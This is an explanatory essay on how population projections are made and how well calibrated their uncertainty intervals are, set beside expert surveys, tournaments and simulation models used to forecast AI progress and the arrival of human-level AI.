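Phase III uses a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value depends on the one before:

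next TFR = μ + ρ × (f − μ) + error

The long-run level is μ, and ρ is the share of the gap to μ that remains after each step. The model uses the pull towards a target described in the section on replacement level and adds a random error. Alkema and colleagues set μ at 2.1 for every country, though the UN later gave each country its own level. For five-year steps, they estimated ρ at 0.906 and the standard deviation of the error at 0.09. Before adding the error, a TFR of 1.3 would rise to about 1.38 in five years.

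The pull towards μ also limits how uncertain the forecast can become, because it keeps shrinking the effect of old errors. The standard deviation levels off at:

0.09 ÷ √(1 − 0.906²) = 0.21

The 95% interval therefore never extends more than about 0.42 children either side of the central forecast, whether for 2100 or 2200. Without the pull, the same errors would widen the interval to 0.75 children either side after 90 years, and it would keep widening.

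### How one country's record informs another's

Alkema and colleagues had at most 11 five-year changes for any country in Phase II, too few for a reliable estimate of five separate parameters. They therefore used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which assumes that every country's parameters come from a common world distribution. The calculation starts from that distribution and updates it with the country's own record. In the simplest case the result is a weighted average:

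estimate = w × country's own value + (1 − w) × world average

The weight w on a country's own value is V ÷ (V + E), where V is the variance between countries and E is the variance of the error in that value. Suppose the fastest five-year decline averages 0.9 children across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and one country has an estimate of 0.4 from its short record, with a standard error of 0.3. Then w is 0.5 and the combined estimate is 0.65. If a longer record reduced the standard error to 0.1, w would be 0.9 and the combined estimate would be 0.45.

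At its fastest, fertility fell by about 1 child per woman every five years in Thailand and by about 0.4 in India. Mozambique's decline had barely begun, so the 95% range for its fastest five-year fall was wide, from about 0.3 to 0.8. Before this model, UN analysts chose one of three fixed curves for each country, and none fitted Mozambique. The new method projected a total fertility rate of 2.6 there in 2045–2050, compared with the UN's 2.4. The model gives no extra weight to data from neighbouring countries. Fertility fell fast in Zimbabwe but slowly in neighbouring Mozambique, so Alkema and colleagues saw no reason to treat them as alike.

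### From simulated paths to an interval

For the 2024 revision, the UN Population Division generated 250,000 possible curves of fertility decline for each country and used them to simulate 2,000 paths of fertility to 2100. On some paths the decline ends early, at fairly high fertility, and on others it continues for decades. The Division combined these with simulated paths of life expectancy and migration and ran the cohort-component calculation on each combination, which gave 2,000 possible populations for every future year. The 95% interval is the range that remains after leaving out the 50 lowest and the 50 highest.

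The width of these intervals varies by country, whereas the high and low variants are 1 child apart everywhere. In the 2011 version, the 80% interval for the TFR in 2045–2050 was 0.50 children wide for Italy, 0.95 for China and 1.57 for Mozambique.

An interval can also show that an outcome is nearly certain. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, gave an 80% interval of 96 million to 184 million for Egypt's population in 2100. Egypt then had 10.7 people aged 20 to 64 for each person aged 65 or over. The 80% interval for that ratio in 2100 was only 1.0 to 2.0, so Egypt will almost certainly age a great deal whatever its total population.

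Until 2024, every simulated path used the same migration assumptions. The intervals therefore left out uncertainty about migration, a component that had explained at least a quarter of the variation in countries' errors in projections 10 or more years ahead. The 2024 revision added an autoregressive model of net migration per 1,000 people, with parameters that again draw on all countries' records. The UN Population Division still warns that any long-range migration assumption is "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect".

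UN analysts also adjusted the new model by hand. For 42 countries, they chose which past years to use. For 28, they chose the year an unusual recent migration flow would end, often assuming that two-thirds of refugees would have gone home by then. For Ukraine, that year was 2026. For 32 countries, they fixed the long-run migration rate, such as a net loss of 0.8 people per 1,000 a year for Mexico until 2100. They also changed the life expectancy settings for 80 countries whose first results looked too high or too low.

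*Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes*, a review of such methods, credits the UN's models with reducing the need for expert judgement, but they evidently still depend on a good deal of it. When analysts set a new central value for migration, all 2,000 paths shift with it, so the interval does not reflect the chance that the analysts chose the wrong value.

### The test on past data

Raftery and several UN demographers tested the method by fitting it to data for 1950–1990, projecting the next 20 years for 159 countries, and comparing the results with what happened. They reported that the projections of population, fertility and life expectancy were "reasonably accurate" and the intervals "reasonably well calibrated". Alkema and colleagues also found their fertility intervals well calibrated in tests starting in 1980 and 1995. But in Fosdick and Raftery's regional test over the same 20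 years, even the better 80% intervals contained the outcome only 75% of the time.

These are good results for a 20-year forecast, but the main test was easier than real forecasting. It left out 38 countries with large HIV epidemics, where life expectancy forecasts had gone badly wrong. Alkema and colleagues took their fertility data from the UN's 2008 revision, so tests of this kind also start from better estimates than anyone had in 1990. And although the researchers estimated the parameters without data from after 1990, they knew what had happened in those years when they chose the equations.

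The test provides hardly any evidence about Phase III, on which the forecasts for 2100 depend. Even by 2010, the 20 countries in that phase had yielded only 52 five-year changes in fertility. The entry rule also biases these data towards recovery, because a country enters the phase only after fertility rises twice in a row, and the second rise is among the changes used to estimate ρ. At least 20 of the 52 changes were therefore increases by definition. South Korea was still in Phase II in the 2024 revision because its fertility had not risen twice in a row, so its very low rates do not affect the long-run level estimated for other countries.

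The estimate of that long-run level has already changed. In 2014, Raftery and colleagues let the level differ between countries and found, using data from 21 countries, that a world average below 1.6 was extremely unlikely. In 2024, the UN used data from 39 countries and estimated the average at 1.62.

### How a 30% chance became 80%

In 2024 the UN Population Division estimated an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Yet its central projection for 2100 was only 6% lower than its June 2013 projection, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024).

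Both can be true because a peak depends on whether growth turns negative, not on how many people there are. Suppose the growth rate at the end of the century is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. A 30% chance that it is negative then implies a central forecast of 0.08% annual growth, while an 80% chance implies a 0.13% annual decline. The difference is only about 0.2 points, which makes the final population 6% smaller if it builds up steadily over 60 years.

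The 6% is the net result of a rise and a later fall. The Week's *The great baby bust* notes that in 2017 the UN expected 11.2 billion people in 2100. The central figure therefore fell by 9% over the next seven years.

A revision this large does not prove that the original 30% was wrong. If the UN's probabilities are calibrated, four-fifths of the forecasts that reach 80% will end in a peak. The chance of reaching 80%, multiplied by 0.8, therefore cannot exceed 30%, so a calibrated forecast that starts at 30% could reach 80% in up to 37.5% of cases. The speed of the revision is more surprising, because it took only ten years and most of the births that will decide the outcome were still in the future. Part of the revision may come from changes of method, such as the switch to annual data in 2022.

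### Births below the interval

In June 2025 Marc Novicoff reported in The Atlantic that birth rates were falling much faster than the UN had projected. The article drew on the work of Fernández-Villaverde, an economist who gathers official birth statistics every year for a class on Latin America's economic history. According to the passage quoted in the University of Pennsylvania's *Family of three*, he first noticed in 2019 that the UN's projections were too optimistic. In AllMind's summary of the research, Colombia had 445,000 births in 2024, while the UN had projected 701,000, and birth rates in countries from Poland to Thailand were below the lower (2.5%) bound of the UN's 95% interval.

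Official data support the Colombian figure. Colombia One's *Concern for Sharp Decline in Colombia's Births* reports 433,678 births in 2025, 20,223 fewer than the year before, which implies about 454,000 in 2024. The UN's projection was 54% higher.

But most of that gap probably existed before the forecast began. Our World in Data's *In Colombia, fertility rates have fallen sharply in recent decades* puts the country's TFR in 2023 at 1.6. Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse Than You Think* (2025) gives Fernández-Villaverde's figure as 1.06. If 454,000 births correspond to a TFR of 1.06, a TFR of 1.6 corresponds to about 685,000 births, close to the UN's 701,000. The UN seems to have projected little change from a starting level that was about 50% too high.

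That is base error, unless the official count misses a great many births. Either way, Colombia is weak evidence against the double-logistic curve. Thailand may be a similar case. Our World in Data estimated its TFR at 1.3 in 2022, but Fernández-Villaverde gave a current rate of 0.8 in the interview with Thompson, and a real fall could hardly explain all of that difference. Poland's TFR is 1.08, according to bne IntelliNews' *The baby bust*. Poland has good birth records, so base error is unlikely to explain why its rate is below the UN's bound. The claim that the Polish and Thai rates are below that bound relies on the comparison in The Atlantic.

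A calibrated model should produce some misses like these. Among 237 countries and areas, about six should fall below the 2.5% bound each year on average, and about six should rise above the 97.5% bound. If countries' errors were independent, more than about 11 below the lower bound would be suspicious. However, the errors share causes. If every pair of countries had the correlation of 0.11 that Fosdick and Raftery found for low-fertility countries without close ties, four or five countries would fall below the lower bound in an ordinary year. About 20 would do so in a year when the shared causes were two standard deviations below normal.

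A handful of misses is therefore not evidence of a fault in the model, especially when a reporter has picked the countries because they missed. A second year of misses in the same countries adds little, because a country below the lower bound one year will probably still be there the next. The consistent direction of the errors is stronger evidence. Births fell short of the UN's projections in 33 of the 37 countries that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick checked.

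The United States, which has excellent birth records, shows how large a miss can be. Starting from its TFR of 2.09 in 2005–2010, the 2011 equations give a 95% interval of 1.81 to 2.37 for 2020–2025. Deseret News (2025) puts the actual rate at around 1.6, more than three standard deviations below the centre. The random errors in the equations were too small for a fall this fast. The assumed return to 2.1 was not the main problem, since the interval would still have been 1.74 to 2.29 with a long-run level of 1.8.

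### What the interval leaves out

The UN's intervals are conditional on its model. They have the stated probability only if fertility really passes through these phases, if low fertility tends to return to a long-run level, and if future surprises are about as large as those since 1950. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of these assumptions is badly wrong, and that a 95% interval would then contain the outcome only half the time. Its real probability of containing the outcome is:

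0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

Raftery and colleagues listed other uncertainties that their method ignored, including those in the starting population, the sex ratio at birth, migration, and the ages at which women give birth and people die. The UN has since dealt with some of these by allowing for errors in past fertility estimates and by simulating migration. Demographers can add such uncertainties one at a time because each is a quantity with a plausible range, but to include uncertainty about the form of the equations, they need other equations to compare.

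The economist Fernández-Villaverde offers an alternative forecast that is close to the UN's low scenario. In an interview republished as Campfyre's *Why has the number of births declined everywhere, all at once?*, he said that "my scenario and their low-fertility scenario are on top of each other." The low scenario puts fertility half a child below the central projection in every country. In the 2011 version of the UN's model, a Phase III country had about a 1% chance of being that far below in the long run. The chance for the whole world would be smaller still, because countries' errors partly cancel. Fernández-Villaverde's forecast is therefore close to impossible under the UN's equations, and an interval calculated from them cannot show how likely it is to be right.

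The strongest defence of the intervals is that they can miss in the first few years and still have good coverage in the long run. In 2011 the 80% interval for China's TFR in 2045–2050 was 1.08 to 2.03. China's TFR was about 1 in 2023, according to Our World in Data, but it has two decades to rise again, and it may do so if Chinese women are postponing births. Part of the shortfall also came from the starting level, because the UN estimated China's TFR at 1.77 for 2005–2010, whereas several researchers put it at about 1.5. But a later rise in the rate would not replace the children who were never born, so an early miss does more lasting damage to a population interval than to a fertility interval.

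The UN also meant each edition to be replaced before 2100. *Overview of the World Population Prospects 2024* (Wilmoth, 2024) notes that the projections are normally updated every two years. Each revision starts from newer birth data and re-estimates the parameters, so errors in one edition help improve the next. That is a fair defence of the system, but it doesn't help someone who has already built a school or set a pension contribution based on an earlier edition. The system also depends on the revisions being published, and the UN had not replaced the 2024 edition more than two years after its release.

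The direction of revisions should also be unpredictable, because a forecaster who expects to lower a figure next time should lower it now. The central projection for 2100 has gone down in all three revisions since 2017. If each direction were equally likely, three revisions in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the model reacts too slowly. The evidence is stronger for individual countries with very low fertility, where critics had warned before 2014 that the model's assumed recovery in fertility was too high.

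Some AI forecasters also build timelines by simulation. They draw values for inputs such as the growth of computing power and the amount a capability requires, calculate an arrival date from each set, and report the range that contains most of the dates. Running more simulations makes that range more precise but does not make the equations used to calculate the dates more likely to be right. The UN's researchers could test their equations on 159 countries, most of them well into their fertility decline or past it. No AI has yet reached human-level ability in general, so the assumption that enough computing power will produce it cannot be tested in a comparable way. A forecaster can allow for this by estimating the probability that the equations are wrong and making a separate, wider forecast for that case. Suppose the simulation gives an 80% chance of arrival between 2029 and 2040, the wider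 forecast gives 40%, and the forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the equations are wrong. The combined probability for those years is 70%.

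## Expert judgement in population and AI forecasting

A simulation cannot give the probability that its own equations are wrong, so forecasters have to estimate it by judgement. Some demographers use judgement from the start, asking experts how high or low birth rates might go and turning the answers into probabilities. AI forecasters rely on expert opinion even more, and the dates that some of their questions asked about have now passed.

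### From an expert's range to a probability

In the 1990s demographers at IIASA divided the world into 13 regions and used discussions with experts to choose a high and a low value for future fertility, mortality and migration in each region. They intended each range to cover about 90% of possible outcomes, and used its midpoint as the central forecast.

Suppose the 90% range for a region's total fertility rate in 2030 is 1.4 to 2.2, with a midpoint of 1.8. In a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes fall within 1.64 standard deviations of the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.4 ÷ 1.64, or 0.24. A computer draws a path for fertility from this distribution, draws paths for mortality and migration in the same way, and runs the cohort-component calculation on all three. After a thousand or more runs, the share of runs in which the population peaks before 2100 is the probability of a peak by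 then.

The method needs far less data than a statistical model, which is useful because few developing countries have long records. But the National Research Council pointed out that experts are often overconfident about probabilities. The demographer Ronald Lee also doubted that an expert could sensibly distinguish a range with 90% coverage from one with 95% or 99%. The standard deviation is 0.16 if the range of 1.4 to 2.2 covers 99% of outcomes, but 0.59, nearly four times as large, if it covers only half of them.

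It is unclear whether the experts were giving ranges for fertility in single years or for its long-run average. The average varies less because highs and lows partly cancel, so for the United States its range needs to be only about 60% as wide. The National Research Council also found no documented procedure for turning the experts' discussions into numbers. The experts considered only the years up to about 2030–2035, and the forecasters made their own assumptions for the rest of the century.

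Another fault of the early simulations was that each run drew one number for fertility and kept it for the whole period, so a region that started above the midpoint stayed above it. This perfect correlation over time ruled out a baby boom followed by a bust. If the experts had meant their estimates to apply to single years, it also exaggerated the uncertainty about long-run population, because years of high and low fertility could not offset each other.

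### How the demographers answered

Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov (2001), in *The End of World Population Growth*, an article in *Nature*, replaced the single draw with a moving average:

fertility in year t = expected fertility + σ × (sum of the latest 31 random draws) ÷ √31

Here σ is the standard deviation the forecasters chose, and each draw comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Consecutive years share 30 of their 31 draws, so the correlation between them is 30/31, or 0.97. Lee had found a correlation of 0.96 for American fertility in the twentieth century. Years a decade apart have a correlation of 0.68, and years more than three decades apart have none. Average fertility over a century varies only about half as much from path to path as fertility in a single late year.

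This fixed the correlation but not the experts' possible overconfidence. One reply is that other methods need judgement too. In the collection edited by Lutz and Goldstein, Keilman and Pham describe a Dutch forecast whose time-series model gave a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.8 children per woman for 2050. The forecasters thought this was too wide, and after studying first births, second births and so on separately, they settled on 1.1 to 2.3, little more than half the width.

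Lutz and Goldstein also argued that users should treat such ranges as indicative rather than as precise objective probabilities. This advice is reasonable but concedes part of the objection, because a pension planner who wants a 90% range needs to know whether outcomes fall inside it 90% of the time. Their stronger argument is that experts can use knowledge that extrapolation leaves out, such as the effect of girls' education on later birth rates.

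### An 85% chance that growth would end

Lutz and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations and found about an 85% chance that the world's population would stop growing before 2100. The chance of a peak was 20% by 2050 and 55% by 2075. Their median forecast peaked at 9.0 billion around 2070 and fell to 8.4 billion in 2100, with an 80% interval of 5.6 to 12.1 billion.

The 85% chance of a peak barely changed when they altered other assumptions. They had assumed that fertility errors in different regions had a correlation of 0.7. Lowering it to zero, along with a smaller cut in the correlation for life expectancy, reduced the width of the 80% interval for 2100 from 6.5 billion people to 4.0 billion but hardly affected the chance of a peak. Adding 10% to the starting population of sub-Saharan Africa also made little difference to that chance. But they did not vary the most important assumption in these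 checks, the level fertility would eventually reach. The UN's main long-range projection at the time was almost identical to theirs until mid-century, then higher, because it assumed replacement-level fertility everywhere.

The UN now gives a similar probability that the world population will peak this century, having raised its estimate from about 30% in 2014 to 80% in 2024. But it expects 10.2 billion people in 2100, 1.8 billion more than the median Lutz and colleagues projected in 2001. They also gave a 60% chance that the population would not exceed 10 billion this century, whereas the UN now expects it to pass that level.

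The forecast's median for world population in 2025 was 7.8 billion, with an 80% interval of 7.2 billion to 8.5 billion. The UN's estimate is about 8.2 billion, inside the interval but 5% above the median. The forecast for sub-Saharan Africa was less accurate. Even in a version that assumed higher starting fertility, the top of the 80% interval for 2025 was 1.13 billion, and the region now has about 1.2 billion people. The experts may have been right that population growth would end but underestimated how large the population would get first.

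### When AI researchers expect human-level AI

The best-known AI surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results for 2022 and 2023 and compares them with 2016. All respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another was when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply.

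| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

These dates depend on how the researchers combine the answers. Each respondent gives three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement. The average can also hide disagreement. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2050 and another gives 10%, the combined forecast is 50%, which neither of them believes.

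The forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months, during which ChatGPT came out. The surveys were very similar, and people from the two conferences covered in 2022 gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else, so the larger sample does not explain the shift. But forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, most of them less than ten years away, moved only one year earlier on average. Respondents seem to have changed their minds much more about the distant future than about the next few years.

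The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2023 dates are 69 years apart, more than five times the shift that drew so much attention. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem more remote.

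Smaller changes in wording mattered too. Half the respondents gave the chance of success by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The other half gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023 the first group's 50% date for all tasks was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change between surveys, but wording cannot explain that change because both surveys used both versions. Grace and colleagues treat such effects as evidence that even the averages are not an accurate guide.

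AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 28 years earlier, although formal validation could take several years.

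### Forecasters with a record to defend

Contests give participants more reason to be careful, because someone will score their forecasts. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt sponsored a contest to forecast progress on four AI benchmarks. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% by June 2022. It was about 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. The best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was also higher than forecast (68% against 57%). Progress in video recognition was close to the forecast, while progress in making image classifiers resist deliberate tampering was slower than expected.

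The much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people chosen mainly for their accuracy on questions about world politics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

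By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened in AI, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
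| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models helped with all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' answers would have implied about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' answers about 1 in 500. Even if the four always occurred together, the superforecasters' answers would imply at most a 2.3% chance.

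Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Demographers also did hardly better than a simple growth rule when forecasting five years ahead, though they did clearly better at 20 years. Nobody yet knows whether AI experts also outperform simple rules over longer periods.

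### A panel that keeps revising

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote long explanations of their answers. These surveys are much more careful than a one-off poll.

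The forecasts have still gone out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one edition of the test.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

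The same survey asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, defined as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Experts gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, a median date of 2050. With the 20% chance that it does not happen this century included, their overall 50% date is in the late 2050s. The superforecasters' median was 2047. They had underestimated AI more than the experts had in the 2022 tournament, but now expected AGI slightly sooner.

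### Whether the errors all run one way

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

Other forecasts have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The respondents had volunteered for a survey about AI and expected human-level AI by about 2030, so they were probably readier than most people to expect fast progress. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly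 too optimistic, since events they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

The direction has also varied over time. AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 expected AI to perform 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey later than their predecessors had expected. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

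Recent errors in AI forecasts also share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so the forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons were all too low. Errors on a dozen benchmarks may therefore come from one misjudgement of the trend, much as a large fall in fertility made all the UN's later forecasts for 2000 too high.

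### Ability and its effects

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy have been more accurate than forecasts of what AI can do. Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. But this was an easy test, because employment, like a population total, changes slowly, and someone who assumed no effect at all would have been just as accurate.

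Forecasters did worse on the most direct effects of AI, such as revenue and use at work. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most panel members expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

The panel has also raised its long-range forecasts of AI's impact. It uses a ten-level scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rating for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The economic data still showed little effect at the time, so both groups were presumably inferring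 future effects from what AI could already do. That inference depends on how quickly firms change their work, which benchmarks do not measure.

### Do good short-range forecasters see further?

Superforecasters have stayed accurate over several years of questions about world politics, but they did worse than experts on AI in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the tournament gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the distant future. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

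Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level AI soon and people who expected it much later made about equally accurate forecasts for 2025. This is understandable, because two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about how long the remaining work will take.

The most direct evidence comes from the 25-year forecasts of Tetlock and colleagues. In the shorter forecasts, specialists had an advantage on the spread of nuclear weapons but none on borders, and accuracy fell faster on borders as the forecasts reached further ahead. An advantage at short range may be a sign that a subject is predictable at longer range, though two subjects are a weak basis for a rule. If the pattern holds for AI, it is discouraging, because the tournament's experts could not beat a simple trend even two or three years ahead.

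More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, a clear win for the experts. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.008, and the superforecasters' lead will be too small to show that they understand the longer-term future better.

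## Disagreement between forecasting models

The three main producers of global population projections use the same arithmetic, but their totals for 2100 differ by up to 1.4 billion people, mostly because they make different assumptions about births. Many AI timeline models also share a structure, and changing one input can shift their forecasts by a decade.

### Three projections for 2100

The table compares the UN's 2024 projection, as published by Scoop, with two others. *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections* (KC, Dhakad and colleagues) presents the Wittgenstein Centre's 2023 edition. *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset, Goren and colleagues, 2020) presents IHME's projection.

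| | UN | Wittgenstein Centre | IHME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak year | Mid-2080s | 2080 | 2064 |
| Peak population | 10.3 billion | 10.1 billion | 9.7 billion |
| Population in 2100 | 10.2 billion | 9.9 billion | 8.8 billion |
| Long-run world fertility (children per woman) | About 1.8 in 2100 | 1.75 eventually | 1.66 in 2100 |
| Main basis for fertility | Past patterns of decline and recovery | Education and expert judgement | Education and contraception |

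All three use the cohort-component method, so they can differ only in the starting population, births, deaths and migration. Migration cancels out in a world total. Deaths could explain the gap between IHME and the UN only if the two assumed very different lifespans. In a population of steady size, the total equals yearly births multiplied by life expectancy. If life expectancy is about 80, IHME would have to assume that people die 11 years younger to get a total 14% below the UN's.

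A small difference in fertility is enough to explain the gap between the IHME and UN population projections, because smaller generations have fewer children. IHME's projected fertility rate for 2100 is about 8% below the UN's. If that difference lasted for three generations, births would be 8% lower in the first, 15% lower in the second and 22% lower in the third. The average is 15%, close to the gap between the two population projections.

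After 2100 the fertility assumption matters far more. In the extension to 2300 that IIASA describes, the central scenario falls by only 2.4% between its peak and 2100, then by 58% over the next two centuries, to 4.2 billion. KC also ran the projection with long-run fertility of 1.5 and 2.0 instead of 1.75. With 30-year generations, fertility of 2.0 would produce almost seven times as many births after 200 years as fertility of 1.5.

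### Education, contraception and past trends

The UN projects each country's fertility from past trends in that country and others. The Wittgenstein Centre also projects how many women will reach each level of education. For example, if women with secondary schooling have two children on average and other women have four, the overall average falls from 3.2 to 2.4 as the share of women with that schooling rises from 40% to 80%. A forecaster who knows that more girls are in school can therefore expect a fall before it appears in the birth rate.

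IHME forecasts how many children each generation of women will have had by age 50. This measure avoids the temporary dips that occur when women postpone births. The main inputs are women's education and the share of women wanting contraception who have it. If every country met the UN's development goals for education and contraception, IHME's projected world population for 2100 would be 6.3 billion, 2.5 billion below its main projection.

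IHME's two main inputs, schooling and contraception, are much less useful where nearly everyone already has both. This is the case in South Korea and the United States, yet South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 while the American rate is about 1.6. Something else must explain the difference, and the two inputs cannot predict how it will change. Education and low fertility may also be correlated partly because both result from other changes, such as higher incomes. In that case, more schooling alone would reduce births by less than the model implies.

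IHME kept the general approach in its 2024 update, *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, and lowered its forecast of world fertility in 2100 to 1.59. The update defends the 2020 method partly on the grounds that it lets researchers assess forecast accuracy. That is an advantage, but testing the model on past decades, when schooling and contraception were spreading quickly, cannot show how accurate it will be once most countries have both.

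The UN's and the Wittgenstein Centre's population projections for 2100 have converged. According to figures quoted by Pielke, the centre projected in 2013 that the population would peak at 9.4 billion in 2070 and fall to 8.9 billion by 2100. In 2018 it raised these figures to 9.7 billion and 9.3 billion. The UN's 2013 projection for 2100 was 10.9 billion, 2 billion above the centre's, and the gap has since shrunk to about 0.3 billion.

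This convergence is only weak evidence that the two projections are now right. The Wittgenstein Centre takes much of its starting data from the UN, so if the UN has overestimated current births in countries such as Colombia, both projections will be too high. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, using newer birth records, expect world population to peak at only 9 billion in 2056. Users may also miss the revisions. Pielke notes that climate researchers were still using the 2013 edition after the centre had replaced it twice.

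The gap between the projections also understates how uncertain future population is. The three totals for 2100 run from 8.8 billion to 10.2 billion, but IHME's 95% interval runs from 6.8 billion to 11.8 billion. Central estimates from different forecasters usually differ by much less than the amount by which any one of them could be wrong.

### Two intervals for France

Forecasters also disagree about uncertainty. Keilman compares two 80% intervals for the population of France. The Uncertain Population of Europe project, which started its simulations in 2003, gave 56.5 million to 82.2 million for 2050, a range of 25.7 million. A later Bayesian forecast by Vianney Costemalle looked almost as far ahead (46 years rather than 47) but gave 68.1 million to 75.0 million for 2070, a range of only 6.9 million.

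Keilman attributes the difference to the forecasters' views of how uncertain fertility, mortality and migration are. Both intervals can be compared with past errors, although neither can yet be checked against its target year. If errors in the growth rate persist, the wide interval implies a typical error of about 0.31 percentage points a year, and the narrow one 0.08. Stoto found an error of 0.28 points in UN forecasts for developed regions, and Keyfitz about 0.2 for developed countries.

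The wide interval is therefore close to the historical record, while the narrow one is based on an error less than half of Keyfitz's typical error. With an error of 0.2 points, an 80% interval for 2070 would be about 17 million people wide. The narrow interval may still contain the actual population, because errors in growth partly offset each other over half a century and France may be easier to forecast than most countries. But anyone using it needs a good reason to believe that French forecasts will be so much more accurate than earlier ones.

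### Whether better methods helped

Later population forecasts for 2000 were more accurate mostly because they didn't look as far ahead. The National Research Council found that country forecasts for that year were off by an average of 18% when made in 1972 and 4% when made in 1994. The first set looked 28 years ahead and the second six. Since the average error grows by about 2.5 percentage points for every five years forecasters look ahead, the extra 22 years explain about 11 of the 14 points.

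When the council compared forecasts of the same length, those from the 1970s were only slightly worse than some from the 1990s. The clearest progress came earlier. Keyfitz found that UN growth-rate forecasts made in the late 1960s had about two-thirds the error of those made in the late 1950s. Starting data continued to improve, and the average base error fell to 2% in two forecasts from the 1990s.

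National forecasters did no better. Keilman (2008) found that official forecasts for 14 European countries had not become more accurate over 25 years. Methods may have improved while people's behaviour became harder to predict.

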